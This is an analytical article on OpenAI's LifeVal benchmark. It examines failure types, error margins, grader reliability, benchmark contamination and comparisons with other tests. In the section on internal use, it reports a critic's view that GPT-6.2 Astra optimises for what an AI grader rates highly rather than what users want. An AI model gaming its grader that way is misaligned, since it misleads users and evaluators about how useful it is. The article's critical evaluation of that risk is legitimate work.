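"Incorrect information or recommendation" was the most stable type of failure across the models. If that means the reward lost to it stayed roughly constant while the total lost fell, wrong information now makes up a much larger share of the total. For example, a constant loss of 8 points would be 16% of the points GPT-5.2 lost but 41% of those GPT-6 Astra lost. This would be bad for users because they can easily see that an assistant has not booked an appointment but may not notice that it has misstated a school's fees.

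Two types of failure became more common with GPT-6 Astra: unfinished actions and statements that it could not verify something. These failures may have hidden some of its progress on other parts of the tasks. They usually do less harm than false information, so two models with equal scores can differ in how safe they are to use.

### Is a lead of 0.6 points meaningful?

Chance affects the comparison in two ways. A model does better on some attempts at the same task than on others. The 169 tasks are also a small sample of what people might ask for, and a different sample might have favored the other model.

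The usual measure of the second effect is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. OpenAI has not published the standard deviation. If it were 25 points, the standard error for the 169 tasks would be 25 ÷ √169, or 1.9 points, and the 95% margin would be about twice that, ±3.8 points. With an average score of 80%, the margin could not be much more than ±6 points, which is what it would be if every task scored either 0 or 100%.

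Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, because a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. What matters then is how much the gap between them varies from task to task. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 15 points:

standard error of the lead = 15 ÷ 13 ≈ 1.15 points

95% margin = 1.96 × 1.15 ≈ ±2.3 points

On this assumption, the gains made by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are clearly real, GPT-5.6's gain of 2.5 points is just outside the margin, and GPT-6 Astra's gain of 0.6 points is well inside it. With the current number of tasks, a lead of 0.6 points would exceed the margin only if the standard deviation were under 4 points, which would require the two models to score almost the same on nearly every task. With a standard deviation of 15 points, OpenAI would need about 2,400 tasks for a lead that small to exceed the margin.

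OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals account only for variation between attempts at the same task. Yang and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing at random from the scores they already had. They redrew the attempts within each task but kept the same 169 tasks every time. The intervals therefore estimate how much the score would change if OpenAI ran the same tasks again, and would be too narrow for a claim about everyday tasks in general.

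Even by that narrower standard, 0.6 points is probably too small. If each model made four attempts per task, and the rewards for a task had a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin on the difference between two models would be about ±1.6 points. Bootstrapping also tends to underestimate the variation when there are few attempts. With only one attempt per task, the estimate would be zero, because every resample would use the same attempt.

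Other benchmarks have similar margins. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists Gemini 4 Argon at 81.1% ± 2.0 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 80.0% ± 2.1 on APEX-1, a test of professional work in areas such as law and medicine.

Some sources of error would remain even with more attempts. LifeVal's stored copy of the web can change, so two models tested months apart may have read different pages. The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol at the xhigh setting, may also be slightly too generous or too strict. OpenAI checked this by asking 17 people to grade one GPT-5.5 attempt at each of 30 tasks, using the same rubrics. Their scores averaged 83.61%, and the grader's averaged 84.20%.

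OpenAI's comparison of the grader with people is reassuring about large errors. The correlation between the two sets of grades was 0.864, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together, so the grader mostly agreed with people about which attempts were better. But 30 attempts are too few to rule out a bias of a few points. If each set of grades had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference between the averages would be about ±3.7 points. The difference OpenAI found, 0.59 points, is itself about as large as GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6. All the attempts came from GPT-5.5, so the comparison also can't show whether GPT-5.6 is more generous to its own work.

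None of this proves that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally capable. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for Sol at roughly 75 minutes. Scoring seven points higher in about half the time is a substantial improvement. But a model that clicks faster and more accurately can still recommend the wrong school, so the improvement may add little to a LifeVal score if most of the remaining lost points come from wrong facts, overlooked chats and unfinished actions.

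### A year of use inside OpenAI

OpenAI had good reasons to use LifeVal during development. Complaints from users arrive only after a release, and many users never notice a mistake.

How much this inflates the scores depends on how OpenAI used them. It would inflate them least if OpenAI noticed a general weakness, such as poor handling of web forms, and trained the model on other forms, because that improvement should carry over to real users. Choosing between versions of a model by their LifeVal scores is riskier. Suppose OpenAI compared ten equally good versions, each with a standard error of 0.6 points from the randomness of its attempts. The highest score would be about 0.9 points too high on average, which is more than GPT-6 Astra's lead. Scoring the chosen version on a fresh set of attempts would remove that error, but the version might still be unusually good at these 169 tasks.

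Training directly on the tasks and their rubrics would distort the scores most. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it kept LifeVal's tasks out of training, but the results make heavy training on them unlikely. A model trained heavily on the 169 tasks and their answers would probably score well above 80%, and the scores would not have levelled off so early.

A model can also learn to please graders in general without seeing the test. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one critic's impression, and the model has no LifeVal score. But an AI also grades LifeVal, so if Mowshowitz is right, a high score for that model would be weaker evidence of usefulness than the same score for an older one.

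The best check would be a second set of tasks that nobody at OpenAI had used to make decisions. OpenAI may already have some, since it planned 702 tasks and has reported results on 169. If GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 80% on unused tasks of similar difficulty, there would be little reason to worry about the year of internal use.

### Why outsiders cannot rerun it

OpenAI has to protect the test itself as well as the task writers' privacy. If it published the rubrics, they would spread across the web and into the training data of future models from OpenAI and its competitors, and later scores would mean less. The stand-in sites would also need maintenance, and a company has little commercial reason to pay for a test that might show a rival in the lead.

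These reasons explain the secrecy, but outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's scores. The company could let them check more of the results without releasing anybody's chats. A table of each model's reward on every attempt, labelled only by task number and area, would be enough to calculate pass rates, scores for each area, and a proper margin of error for GPT-6 Astra's lead. To compare other companies' models, OpenAI could let an independent evaluator run them on its own servers, with the task writers' consent.

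### Comparing the score with other tests

There are no LifeVal scores for other companies' models, and scores on similar benchmarks are not a substitute. *LifeSearch* (2026), for example, has 203 research tasks from daily life and work, in Chinese and English, and the best of the 12 agents tested scored 63.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% on LifeVal, but the 17-point difference does not show that the model is better than that agent, or that LifeVal is easier.

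The two percentages measure different things. *LifeSearch* grades research reports, using 4,014 criteria for coverage and factual accuracy, or about 20 per task. LifeVal also gives points for actions such as submitting a form, and for using facts from a person's own records. Rubric writers can raise or lower a score by changing the criteria, even if the model's work stays the same. For example, if a model earns 6 points on a rubric of ten one-point criteria, and the writers add five easy ones that it also meets, its score rises from 60% to 73%.

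GPT-5.5 has an average reward of 77.4% on LifeVal and a pass rate of 25.7% on LifeSciBench. The model may well be better at household paperwork than at biology, but the difference can't be measured from these figures, because LifeVal's average includes partial credit and LifeSciBench's pass rate counts only attempts that reach 70%. *LifeSearch*, however, ran its 12 agents with the same tools and instructions, so its scores can be used to compare those agents with each other. LifeVal's scores can be used in the same way to compare five OpenAI models.
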